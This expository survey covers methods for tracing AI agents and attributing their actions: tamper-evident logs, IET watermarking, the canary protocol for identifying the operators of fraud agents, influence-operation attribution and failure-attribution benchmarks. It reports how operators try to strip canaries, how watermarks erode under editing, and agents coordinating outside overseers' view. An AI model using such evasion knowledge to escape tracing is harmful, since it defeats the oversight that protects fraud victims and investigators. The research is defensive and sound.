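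HANSARD has no test results. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system", and they have not calibrated ρ or measured how much the witnesses would slow agents down. Its parts are credible because hash chains and transparency logs already work elsewhere. It is unknown whether a company could afford to watch all five points in a busy system.

### When only the text survives

All of these methods assume that somebody kept a log. Suppose the agency's agents write Ruth a report comparing her flight options, she pastes it into an email, and the agency later deletes its records. The agents' names are gone, and the report reads as one continuous text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for this case, Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), which hides a signal in each agent's choice of words.

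A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. Often several choices would do equally well, such as "cheap" and "inexpensive". IET uses this freedom:

1. Each agent receives its own secret key, and a trusted auditor keeps a registry of which key belongs to which agent.
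2. Before an agent chooses a token, software uses its key and the preceding text to shuffle the vocabulary into a new order.
3. The software slightly raises some scores and lowers others, in a pattern that also depends on the key. It then restores the original order and lets the agent choose.

A reader won't notice that the agent picked "inexpensive" slightly more often than it otherwise would have. The auditor can detect the pattern by repeating the shuffle with each key in the registry:

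1. For every token and every key, the auditor calculates how strongly that key would have favoured the token.
2. The auditor averages these scores over a sliding window of 64 tokens. The true author's key tends to give a positive average, while the other keys give averages near zero.
3. In each window, the auditor measures how far the leading key is ahead of the runner-up. Where one agent stops and another starts, the window contains text from both, and the lead usually shrinks. A running total of these changes shows where to place the boundary.
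4. The auditor assigns each segment to the agent whose key fits it best.

The order of the segments shows whose text followed whose, but not who sent messages to whom, because agents may have worked at the same time or exchanged messages that don't appear in the report.

#### How well it works

IET assigned 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in tests where all the agents ran on the same small open model. Nian and colleagues used 484 samples for each arrangement of agents. The recovered segments overlapped with the real ones by 81% to 84% on average, calculated as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either.

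IET was the most accurate method at dividing the text by author in every arrangement, but with four agents it beat the best older method by only about three percentage points. Older ways of hiding a signal, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached up to 84% accuracy. A statistical method that used no hidden signal, only the similarity of each passage to a prototype of each agent, reached 73% to 77%. Two ordinary language models, also working without a hidden signal, got less than a third of tokens right, so comparing IET with them alone overstates its advantage. IET had a much larger lead in recovering the order in which the agents wrote.

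To see whether the signal made agents worse at their work, the researchers gave them 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school mathematics problems. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. With so few problems, they could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points, and the results are weak evidence about the quality of prose. A stronger signal would be easier to detect, but the researchers chose a moderate one to protect performance.

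They also tested what happens when someone edits the text afterwards, using four agents and telling the auditor where the real boundaries were:

| Change to the text | Relative change in token accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cutting off the last quarter | −0.6% |
| Translating into French and back | −2.4% |
| Translating into Chinese and back | −5.3% |
| Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text | −5.6% |

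When the researchers redacted names, email addresses and other personal details by replacing them with placeholders, accuracy hardly changed in most arrangements and fell slightly in two of the three with six agents. This is expected, because the signal is spread over all the words.

Nobody who edited the text in these tests was trying to remove the signal, and Nian and colleagues expect heavier rewriting to erode it. Short messages are also a problem, because no statistical method could identify the author of a single word, such as the "GO" that one agent posted during the July intrusion. Tool calls and prices probably carry little signal too, because the model has few alternatives.

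Knowing who wrote each passage also doesn't reveal who made the mistake. With the agents' names removed from records of failed tasks, an automated judge using IET found the responsible agent in less than a quarter of cases. With the names intact, the same judge found it in only 33% to 54%, so much of the difficulty doesn't come from missing names. If the booking agent copies a paragraph from the search agent, the paragraph still carries the search agent's signal, although the booking agent decided to include it.

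### Who should hold the keys

IET requires more trust in the auditor than a digital signature does, because the key that detects an agent's signal can also produce it. Anyone who obtained the registry could write a damaging message that appeared to come from the agency's agent. Nian and colleagues assume that agents are honest and leave forgery out of scope.

The registry should stay secret and belong to someone who runs none of the agents. A court should be wary of IET evidence if the company that held the keys would gain from the result. IET also requires each agent to have software that can adjust its model's scores, so a firm that rents a model would need the vendor's help.

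The size of the registry may also affect accuracy. Adding eight keys that belonged to no agent in the text barely reduced accuracy, but the largest registry tested had only 14 keys, and a national one might have millions.

### Who should hold the logs, and for how long

A log that would let Ruth prove her case would also reveal a great deal about her. It might contain her conversations with the assistant, her calendar, her budget and the names of the services her agents contacted. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a transparency service could expose such records to many more people than took part in the original conversation.

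Registering only hashes reduces this risk. Sardianos and colleagues propose that each company publish its roots continuously and disclose the contents only when the law requires it. The airline could then prove that a record was genuine without opening its whole log. But a hash can't restore contents the airline has destroyed, so for valuable transactions it makes sense for a second party to keep an encrypted copy.

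A hash can also reveal what a record says if the contents are easy to guess. If a record contains only Ruth's name and a round price limit, anyone can hash a few hundred likely versions and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing prevents this. Even then, the registration shows that something happened at a particular time. The size of the log can also be revealing. Steele and colleagues point out that if a log contains only notices of security breaches, a receipt for one notice shows how many came before it.

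Companies can keep hashes for years at little cost, but the longer they keep the contents, the greater the risk to Ruth's privacy. Deleting them too early is also a problem. Sardianos and colleagues note that the six-month minimum retention period in the EU's AI Act is short compared with how long an intruder can go unnoticed or a lawsuit can last.

Crosby and Wallach describe how a log's operator can delete old records and prove that it deleted nothing else. The operator labels each record, for example with an expiry date, and includes a summary of the labels at every level of the tree. The airline could use this method to delete expired records, but Ruth would still have to complain before hers expired.

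## Tracing agents that do not identify themselves

Credentials, linked logs and transparency logs help only if operators use them, and an operator running a fraud has no reason to. Suppose an AI agent posing as a letting agent called Claire asks Tom for a £900 deposit on a flat in Leeds that does not exist. Tom has all its messages, but nothing in them shows who runs it. If the operator rents the model, the vendor has a log of the same conversation under a customer's account, but no way to pick it out from millions of others.

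Ordinary police work may not identify the agent's operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that an internet address leads at best to a hosting company, and that the operator can abandon the account on the letting site. A court can order a vendor to disclose records, but investigators first have to know which vendor to ask and roughly which session they want. A signal hidden in the agent's own writing, like IET's, doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to build it into the agent beforehand. Tom instead needs a signal that passes from his messages into the vendor's log.

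### Planting a canary

The protocol that *Who Owns This Agent?* proposed in May 2026 provides one, called a canary. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so distinctive content planted in Tom's messages ends up in the vendor's log, next to the customer's account number. The protocol has four steps:

1. An authorised party, such as a police unit, lists possible canaries that would suit the setting. It picks a few at random, keeps the choice secret, and works them into something the agent will read. In Tom's case, the police could write his next few replies.
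2. The police note when the agent read the replies. They send every participating vendor the chosen canaries, a short time window around that moment, and the number of canaries that should count as a match.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in the window and ranks those with enough canaries.
4. The vendor's staff review the list. They can warn or suspend an account themselves, or pass the result to the police, who then have a particular account to name in a legal request.

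Claire is an easy target because Tom can write to it whenever he likes. Other agents choose whom to contact, so the police have to guess where they will go next. If an agent is working through a company's staff directory, the police can put canaries in the mailbox of the next employee on the list. If it is moving through a network, they can leave a file on the next server, with an alarm that records when something opens it. A wrong guess wastes the canary but doesn't incriminate anyone, because without an alarm the police have no time window to search.

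A file like that on Hugging Face's servers might have shortened the nine days it took to connect the July 2026 intrusion to OpenAI. The file would have helped only if OpenAI had searched its own test runs as well as its customers' accounts.

### Exact strings and shared properties

The simplest kind, a lexical canary, is an exact sequence of characters. Tom might write that his bank's reference for the transfer is LDS-7Q4-88213, a number the police have just invented. A filename or case number would also work if it appears nowhere else in the window.

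In tests, searching for lexical canaries recovered every reference code the researchers put into a conversation and every random identifier they put into a web server's responses. It was harder to get a canary to the model, because software often cleans up a web page before the model reads it. Visible text generally survived this cleaning better than hidden fields. Canaries in the best placements still reached the model more than 60% of the time when a second language model extracted the page's contents first.

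The search also takes little compute. The amount depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the vendor's whole archive. In a benchmark with up to 13,000 documents, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the tokens that vendors already store was about twice as fast as searching the text character by character.

But a lexical canary can easily fail, even when nobody is trying to evade tracing. If Claire were a telephone agent, its speech recognition might get the reference number wrong, and an agent in a long conversation may lose the number when it replaces earlier messages with a summary. *Who Owns This Agent?* therefore recommends lexical canaries for accidents, such as a badly configured price-checking agent that floods a website with requests, and doesn't rely on them against an operator who expects to be traced.

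A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as its meaning, tone or structure. The police might have Tom sound irritated, answer questions with questions, and explain that he needs to live near the hospital where he works. These properties usually remain if the agent translates or summarises his messages. To find them, the vendor runs a classifier, a program that estimates whether a session has each property. The classifier can read the text or the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. Vendors already monitor activations for safety. However, they would have to store the classifier's inputs until the search, so a victim who complains months later may be too late.

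Many people sound irritated, and no single property like this can identify a session, so the vendor looks for a combination. The police plant *k* canaries, and a session matches if the classifier finds at least *m* of them. Setting *m* below *k* allows for canaries that are lost on the way or that the classifier misses.

### Does removing them harm the agent?

The paper's most ambitious claim is that an operator can't reliably remove semantic canaries without making the agent worse at its job. The argument depends on how the police draw up their list. It should be long, so that the operator can't tell which canaries the police chose. The properties should be about equally common and look ordinary in context, so that none stands out. The researchers had Claude check how often each property appeared in 500 ordinary examples, and they discarded the rarest and the most frequent. Each property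 should also carry information that the agent needs. For example, Claire can't talk Tom into paying without knowing that he is nervous about the deposit. If the operator strips that out, her arguments won't address his actual concern.

The police have an advantage when an operator does not know which properties will be checked. If the police choose five properties from a list of 30 and require three matches, an operator who knows only the list would have to suppress 28 of the 30 to be certain of avoiding three matches, since any three left could be among the five chosen.

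The evidence for the claim is decent but incomplete. The researchers built a hacking agent and gave it 15 exercises that each required finding a hidden flag. It succeeded in 46% of attempts without canaries. With six semantic canaries it succeeded in 39%, which fell to 17% when the operator tried to remove them. With seven, it succeeded in 31%, which fell to 9%. Trying to remove the canaries therefore more than halved the agent's success rate, although the canaries themselves also seem to have lowered it.

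In conversations with nine canaries, the agent lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in the messages when it tried to remove the canaries, and the vendor still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. Losing that many numbers would seriously hinder an agent that collects deposits. But the researchers measured these losses with more canaries than they used in their main detection tests, so it is unknown how much information an agent would have lost by escaping detection in those tests.

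### Detection rates

The main tests covered three kinds of agent and used five semantic canaries each time. The communication agents held twelve-turn conversations written by another language model. The web agents read pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the cyber agent did the hacking exercises. The researchers also tested two operators who tried to remove the canaries, one who knew nothing about the list of possible properties and one who knew all of it.

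| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | Detected, no removal | Detected, operator doesn't know the list | Detected, operator knows the list | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Tracing worked best with web pages when the operator was determined to evade it, because web pages repeat information. A page's headings, menus and text all show its purpose, while a conversation may include a detail such as a hospital only once. This makes tracing harder for fraud victims, whose evidence is usually a conversation. Planting more canaries helps. With nine in a conversation and four needed for a match, the vendor found 99.4% of marked conversations when nobody interfered.

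Some of these figures are probably too favourable. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier may have found more properties in them partly because they contained more text. There were only 150 unmarked hacking sessions, compared with 180,000 conversations and about 200,000 web pages, so a single false match changes the false-match rate for hacking sessions by 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also ran all the tests on their own data, and a vendor's live logs would contain far more varied sessions.

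### How many innocent sessions match

A false-match rate of 1.5% sounds low, but a large vendor may have to search a great many sessions. Suppose a million sessions fall within the window, and each canary turns up by chance in one session out of 100. If the canaries are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't make another more likely, the expected number of innocent sessions that contain all of them is:

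```
expected false matches = sessions × (chance per canary)^(number of canaries)

three canaries:  1,000,000 × 0.01³ = 1
four canaries:   1,000,000 × 0.01⁴ = 0.01
```

With three canaries, the police should expect one innocent session on the list, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. A fourth canary reduces that chance to about 1%. If the police plant five and require all five, the expected number of innocent sessions is 0.0001, but if they allow for a lost canary by accepting any four, it rises to about 0.05.

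The calculation fails if the canaries tend to occur together. Someone who is nervous about a deposit is more likely to ask about the contract and to mention a bad experience with a previous landlord. Suppose the first canary still appears in one session out of 100, but each further canary then has a one-in-ten chance of appearing. Ten innocent sessions would match all four canaries, instead of 0.01, and 100 would match three. If the canaries always occurred together, 10,000 sessions would match however many the police planted.

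*Who Owns This Agent?* measures false matches directly, because how common each property is doesn't determine how often they occur together. The cyber results suggest that they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Unmarked hacking sessions showed an average of 6.3 of the 28 listed properties, or 22.5%. If the properties were independent, about 1% of unmarked sessions would have matched at least four of five. The measured rate was 3.6%, although with so few sessions part of the difference could be chance.

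At the rates in the table, a search of a million sessions would wrongly return 15,000 if they were all innocent conversations, 36,000 if they were hacking sessions, and 106,000 if they were sessions reading web pages. A stricter setting, with nine canaries in a conversation and six needed for a match, cut the false-match rate to 0.20%, or 2,000 innocent conversations in a million. However, the vendor then found only 79.0% of the marked conversations. A semantic search of a busy window therefore produces a shortlist, which is how the researchers present it. A lexical match on a long random reference number can come much closer to identifying one account, because such a number hardly ever occurs by chance.

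Repeating the search should shorten the list. If the police plant fresh canaries on three evenings, and 1.5% of a million accounts match by chance each time, only about three accounts should match by chance on all three evenings. The real number would be higher, because an account that talks to nervous tenants on Monday probably also does so on Tuesday. The method also assumes that the same account handles Tom's conversation every evening.

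### From one account to an operation

Claire's operator may have 50 accounts, each with a different name and a fictitious flat. Schroeder and colleagues warn that one person could run thousands of AI personas at once, with different personalities and posting habits. Police who find one account still need to work out which others belong to the same operator. If a letting site has not used a canary, it may have only the accounts' public behaviour as evidence. Investigators usually compare the infrastructure that accounts share, when they are active, and what they write.

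Shared infrastructure can be the best evidence. Two accounts that pay with the same card, or keep files in the same private storage, are probably connected. In July 2026 a shared storage account helped link OpenAI's agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. A shared IP address is much weaker evidence if it belongs to a VPN, a service that relays traffic to hide its origin, because thousands of unrelated people may use the same address.

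#### Timing

People's working hours can suggest where they are. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a small network of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote their prompts in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. In an earlier case, OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) found the same working hours among accounts that produced Spanish-language articles for Latin American news sites. Working hours can't identify a particular company, but some of the sites linked the articles' supposed author to a named company in China, which gave investigators another lead.

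An agent's software can give its activity a regular rhythm, even if the agent runs day and night. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the software behind many agents wakes them every four hours. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses that regularity to separate agents that run by themselves from agents that a person keeps prompting. When the site reopened after a 44-hour shutdown, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. This fits the paper's explanation that people had to log these agents back in and did so on their own schedule.

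Irregular timing can't be a general sign of a human, though. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found irregular timing in 99 of them. One had posted or commented 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to type. The two results may be compatible, because the busiest agents could easily differ from the rest.

A more basic weakness of using regular timing for tracing is that strangers who install the same software may have agents that all become active every four hours. An investigator who groups accounts by that interval will group unrelated users of the software together.

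Registration data can link many agents to one account, but the link doesn't prove that one person directed what they all posted. In *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents on Moltbook, one X account was linked to 2,328 agents, while no other account was linked to more than four. The dataset also includes agents whose every comment in a particular forum drew further activity from other agents within a set time. These agents might be cueing the others, or they might be posting in a busy forum where somebody nearly always comments next. Because a simple count of interactions can mislead, *MoltGraph* treats coordination as a matter of who responds to whom and when.

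#### Content and shared models

Schroeder and colleagues explain that detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for behaviour so similar that independent accounts would be unlikely to produce it. AI weakens this method in two ways. One operator's agents can write in many styles, so a detector may miss them. Agents that belong to unrelated people may also write alike because they use the same model, which makes them look like a group.

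The second problem grows with the number of accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. If one in a million pairs of independent people would use the same odd phrase, the investigator should expect about 50 matching pairs by chance. Now suppose all 10,000 accounts have asked the same popular model about the same news story, which raises the chance of a match to one in 1,000. The investigator should then expect about 50,000 matching pairs, even if no two accounts share an operator.

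To compare accounts fairly, investigators would therefore need to know how similar two unrelated accounts become when they use the same model for the same task. They can estimate this by giving the model the same question many times from separate accounts. Evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as an unpublished document that both accounts quote, remains useful, as does a shared purpose that few outsiders would have. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported banning a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted one little-known body, the International Burke Institute.

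Agents may coordinate without having a common operator, because they can read one another's posts and start to act together. Schroeder and colleagues expect that tracing commands to their source will matter less if groups of agents develop their own norms and division of labour.

### Two influence operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, shows that a vendor can see much more than outsiders can. OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, both groups connected through VPNs, so their IP addresses alone would have revealed little. The language of their prompts was more helpful, since the Russian group wrote mainly in Russian and the Iranian group mainly in Persian.

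The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America that claimed to study the Indian diaspora, and they used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents that damaged Ukraine's reputation. They also used it to write progress reports to their superiors. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, those reports revealed more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Readers of the forged documents could not have seen the reports, but OpenAI had them because the operators used ChatGPT for both.

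The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen publications between July 2025 and October 2026. To a reader, they would have looked like seven separate writers, but OpenAI could see that one group of accounts was polishing the articles and drafting the pitches to editors.

OpenAI still didn't name a person in either case. It found evidence connecting the Russian operation to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but didn't firmly attribute the operation to it. It didn't identify who ran the Iranian one. So OpenAI had largely worked out which accounts belonged together, but not fully who operated them.

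The Russian case also shows that grouping can implicate innocent people. The research centre employed local staff who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did honest research without knowing who was paying them. An investigator who treated everyone connected with the centre as part of the operation would have accused them too.

These operations are limited evidence about agents because people ran them. OpenAI said they closely resembled influence operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Autonomous agents might write far more progress reports than these operators did, or none at all.

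### When the vendor can't help

The canary protocol doesn't work if the operator runs the model on its own machines, because no vendor receives the canary. Police who seized the machines might find the canary in the operator's logs, but by then they would already have found the operator.

*Who Owns This Agent?* leaves self-hosted models out of scope and argues that even capable criminals will use a vendor's models despite the logging, because those models are better. It cites a lone operator who reportedly combined Claude Code with GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. This trade-off is becoming less attractive. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago the best public closed model first matched the scores of today's leading open-weight models. As of 3 December 2026, it was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model,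 and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. By this measure, a criminal who avoids vendors gives up about three months of progress. That may matter in an attack on a well-defended network, but it hardly matters to Claire's operator, since a much older model could answer questions about a flat.

Self-hosting still takes money and skill. Hugging Face managed it within hours in July 2026, but it is an AI company. Many operators instead rent open-weight models, which makes the hosting company the vendor. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. If hosts like Fireworks keep logs and answer requests, the protocol could reach a good deal of open-weight use.

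Stolen accounts cause a different failure. If Claire's operator uses a florist's stolen access key, the search will lead to the florist instead of the operator. This still helps, because the vendor can cancel the key, stop the fraud and check where the requests came from. But the police shouldn't assume the account holder is the culprit. The same applies if hidden instructions have taken over an honest person's agent.

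The protocol also assumes that the vendor searches honestly. A vendor in another country may ignore the request, and one that profits from a large customer may not look very hard. The police would find it difficult to detect a careless search, because a thorough one would also find nothing if the agent used another vendor's model or never received the canaries.

Operators also move between vendors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malicious software and asked it about automating more of the work through DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. The report also attributes an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published the details, so when a vendor keeps its investigations private, other vendors may miss the parts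 of an operation that ran on their own services.

### Searching everyone's conversations

To find Claire, the vendor has to search the conversations of everyone else who was using its models at the time. Under the protocol, the search takes place inside the vendor and the police see only the matches. Honest operators also don't have to register their agents or identify themselves to every service, as they might under a system of agent IDs. But if a search returns 15,000 innocent conversations, somebody at the vendor may have to read many of them, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts.

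A government could also misuse the search deliberately. The vendor receives only a list of properties and a time window, which doesn't prove that anyone planted anything. An official could request sessions in which a frightened user asks in a minority language about crossing a border, and the classifiers that detect Tom's nervousness would find those people too.

Lexical searches carry a similar risk. Any passage long enough to be unique can serve as a canary. If an employee pastes a confidential memo into a chatbot and asks whether it describes a crime, an employer with access to the search could submit a sentence from the memo and learn which account pasted it.

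*Who Owns This Agent?* recommends accepting requests only from authorised parties, keeping an auditable log of them, and having the vendor's abuse team or lawyers review each one before anyone acts on it. It also recommends basing the number of matching canaries required on the consequences of a mistake. This seems right, because a vendor might reasonably send a warning on evidence that would not justify an arrest. Schroeder and colleagues want similar controls, including a democratic mandate and independent audits, on systems that look for coordinated accounts. They expect these systems to mistake some real people for bots, and warn that false accusations could become a way to discredit opponents.

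Vendors could require the police to deposit a hash of their chosen canaries with the vendor or a court before planting any, and to reveal the list afterwards. The hash would prove that the police hadn't chosen the canaries later to fit a person they already suspected. It wouldn't prove that they had planted the canaries, so the vendor should also ask to see the messages or files that carried them, which an official searching without grounds wouldn't have.

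## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

An operator that knows its own agents caused a problem still has to find out which of them made the decisive mistake, even if it has a complete log of every message and tool call in order. Researchers call this failure attribution, and since 2025 they have built several tests of how well software can do it.

### The decisive error

Suppose Marta, who owns a bakery, asks a team of AI agents how much flour she used last year. The log has six steps:

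1. The planner asks the file agent for the number and size of the bags on last year's invoices.
2. The file agent reports 840 bags of 25 kg. The invoices say 16 kg.
3. The calculator multiplies the two numbers and gets 21,000 kg.
4. The planner asks the checker to compare the figures with the invoices.
5. The checker approves the figures without opening the invoices.
6. The writer tells Marta that she used 21,000 kg.

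The right answer is 13,440 kg. Marta sees the error at step 6, but the wrong number entered the run at step 2. The calculator's arithmetic was correct, and the writer only repeated a number it had received.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a formal definition of the mistake to look for. They call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a successful one:

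```
Z(τ)    = 1 if run τ fails, 0 if it succeeds
τ(i,t)  = run τ after correcting agent i's action at step t

(i,t) is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

answer  = the decisive error with the smallest t
```

Steps before *t* stay the same, and later steps follow from the correction. If the file agent reports 16 kg, the calculator gets 13,440 and Marta receives the right answer, so step 2 is a decisive error. Step 5 is also a decisive error, because a checker that opened the invoices would have caught the mistake in time. When several steps qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, which here is step 2.

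The definition is imprecise about what happens after the corrected step. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the later actions also change so as "to ensure correctness", which assumes that no later step contains another mistake. A real rerun can't guarantee that. If the calculator had also got its sum wrong, correcting step 2 alone would have left Marta with a wrong answer, and step 2 would count as decisive only if the calculator's mistake were assumed to be corrected too.

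### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset, published in May 2025, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. Of the logs, 126 are five to ten steps long and come from teams that a program assembled separately for each task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and are up to 130 steps long. The tasks were questions that required work such as searching the web or reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total deciding which agent and step were to blame for each failure.

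The researchers then asked language models to do the same, in three ways:

- **Whole log at once:** The model reads the full log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** The model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Repeated halving:** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half, and continues until one step remains.

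GPT-4o found the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5% of the time on average), but it then found the right step only 8.7% of the time. It found the right step most often when it read the log step by step (14.2%), but it then found the right agent only 32.1% of the time. A random choice would have found the right step 11.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think that a model needs the whole log to compare the agents but has trouble picking out individual steps in a long text. In the longest logs, of more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

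The methods also differ in how many tokens they use. On the Magentic-One logs, reading everything at once used about 17,000 tokens per log, and reading step by step used about 88,000. Combining them, by using the first method to choose an agent and the second to search only that agent's steps, raised step accuracy on these logs to 12.3% and used about 149,000 tokens.

These scores are out of date. They were low partly because of the prompt. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps and added a reminder of the instructions the human experts had followed, which raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 6% to 24%. Models have also improved. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic with plain prompts. The models found the right step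 in 43% to 52% of short logs and 25% to 39% of long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the dataset. If that was the sample, a single long log changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points, so the order of the models means little, but the improvement since 2025 is much too large to be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues also found signs that models' internal computations contain information about errors that is missing from their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers that small open-weight models compute internally as they read a log. For one model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short logs, while the best of three prompts found it in 14%. Unlike the prompted model, the classifier was trained on labelled logs from the same dataset, so some of its advantage may come from learning where these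 experts tended to place the error.

### How much of the run the analyst can see

The logs in Who&When record what each agent produced but not everything it received. In Marta's case, such a log might show the checker's approval but not its instructions. If the checker was asked to check only the multiplication, it did what it was asked, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (April 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much a fuller record helps to locate a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems, including one that repairs software, and recorded each step's full input, the agents' instructions and the system's design. GPT-4o, with tools for looking through the log, found the right step in 30% of runs when it had the full record and in 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. It found the right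 agent in 66% and 54% of runs, respectively. The paper's headline improvement of up to 76% is the relative increase from 17% to 30%.

Most of the loss came from the missing inputs. With the description of the system but without the inputs, step accuracy was 19%. Chen and colleagues also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. Low scores on Who&When are therefore partly a result of incomplete logs. Operators also have a good reason to store inputs, although inputs are likely to contain customers' private data.

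Mistakes early in a run were the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% when the labelled step fell in the first third of the log, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may look reasonable until the steps that depend on it fail.

Chen and colleagues' scores can't be compared with those on Who&When, because the two use different definitions of the failure step. Chen and colleagues define it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. Under this rule, the failure step in Marta's log is step 5, where the checker approves the figures. An analyst who answered "step 2" would score zero, although the same answer would be correct on Who&When.

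The definition is also hard to apply literally, because it counts failure as inevitable only if every possible continuation fails. A language model's output is partly random, so the writer at step 6 could conceivably have reopened the invoices unprompted. In practice, the people labelling the runs have to decide whose job it was to catch the mistake, which is a judgement about duties as well as causes.

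### Following an error through the run

Several newer methods try to trace how a mistake travels from one agent to another. The most successful of them on Who&When is probably EMFA, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, published in October. It works in five stages:

1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, such as the writer's answer to Marta.
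2. It works out which steps used information from which earlier steps, and follows those links backwards from the answer to the calculator and then to the file agent.
3. It goes forward again along the same links, while a language model marks where an error enters, where it merely passes through, and where an agent corrects it.
4. It looks separately for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work.
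5. It selects up to four suspects and asks a language model whether correcting each one would have saved the run.

The search for loops matters more than one might expect. Without it, step accuracy on the short logs fell from 50% to 33%.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, August 2026) instead trained a small neural network on labelled logs. The network combines each step's text with three other kinds of evidence. The preceding steps help show whether the action was out of place, the following steps show its effects, and a summary of the agent's other actions shows how that agent usually behaves. The network has fewer than ten million parameters and runs on an ordinary desktop graphics card.

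Jiang and colleagues tested ASCon on TracerTraj, a collection of runs that software labelled, partly by planting errors. They report that ASCon, which had trained on other runs from the same collection, found the right agent in 81.0% of runs and the right step in 63.3%. When they tried it on Who&When without further training, it found the right agent in 45.7% of logs and the right step in 20.1%. The drop suggests that operators should test such a network on their own agents before relying on it.

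The table below compares results on Who&When only. It combines the published scores so that each of the 184 logs counts equally, and it uses tests in which the analysing model wasn't given the right answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 51.9% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o, repeated halving (2025) | 32.0% | 13.5% |
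| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 28.1% | 13.2% |
| ASCon alone | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole log at once | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's predictions | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |

EMFA uses the same model as the 2025 methods, so its improvement over them must come from how it organises the search. ASCon performs poorly on its own but nearly doubles DeepSeek's step accuracy, perhaps because it narrows the search to a few candidates.

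Small differences between the best methods deserve less attention. On the long logs, EMFA beat the previous best method by 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58. EMFA also has built-in rules for common disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. These rules could easily match the judgements of the experts who labelled Who&When better than they match other people's.

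### Changing a step and running it again

All of these methods involve guessing from a log what would have happened if one step had been different. Even EMFA's final stage, which Liao and colleagues call counterfactual verification, relies on a model's prediction. A more direct test is to change the step and run the system again.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool for doing this:

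1. The tool records exactly what an agent had in front of it at each step, including its instructions, its tools and the messages so far.
2. An engineer chooses a step. The tool keeps everything before that step as it was.
3. The same model makes the decision at that step again, and the run continues to its end.
4. The tool repeats this many times and counts how often the run fails.

The engineer can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the earlier messages, or switch to another model from that step onwards.

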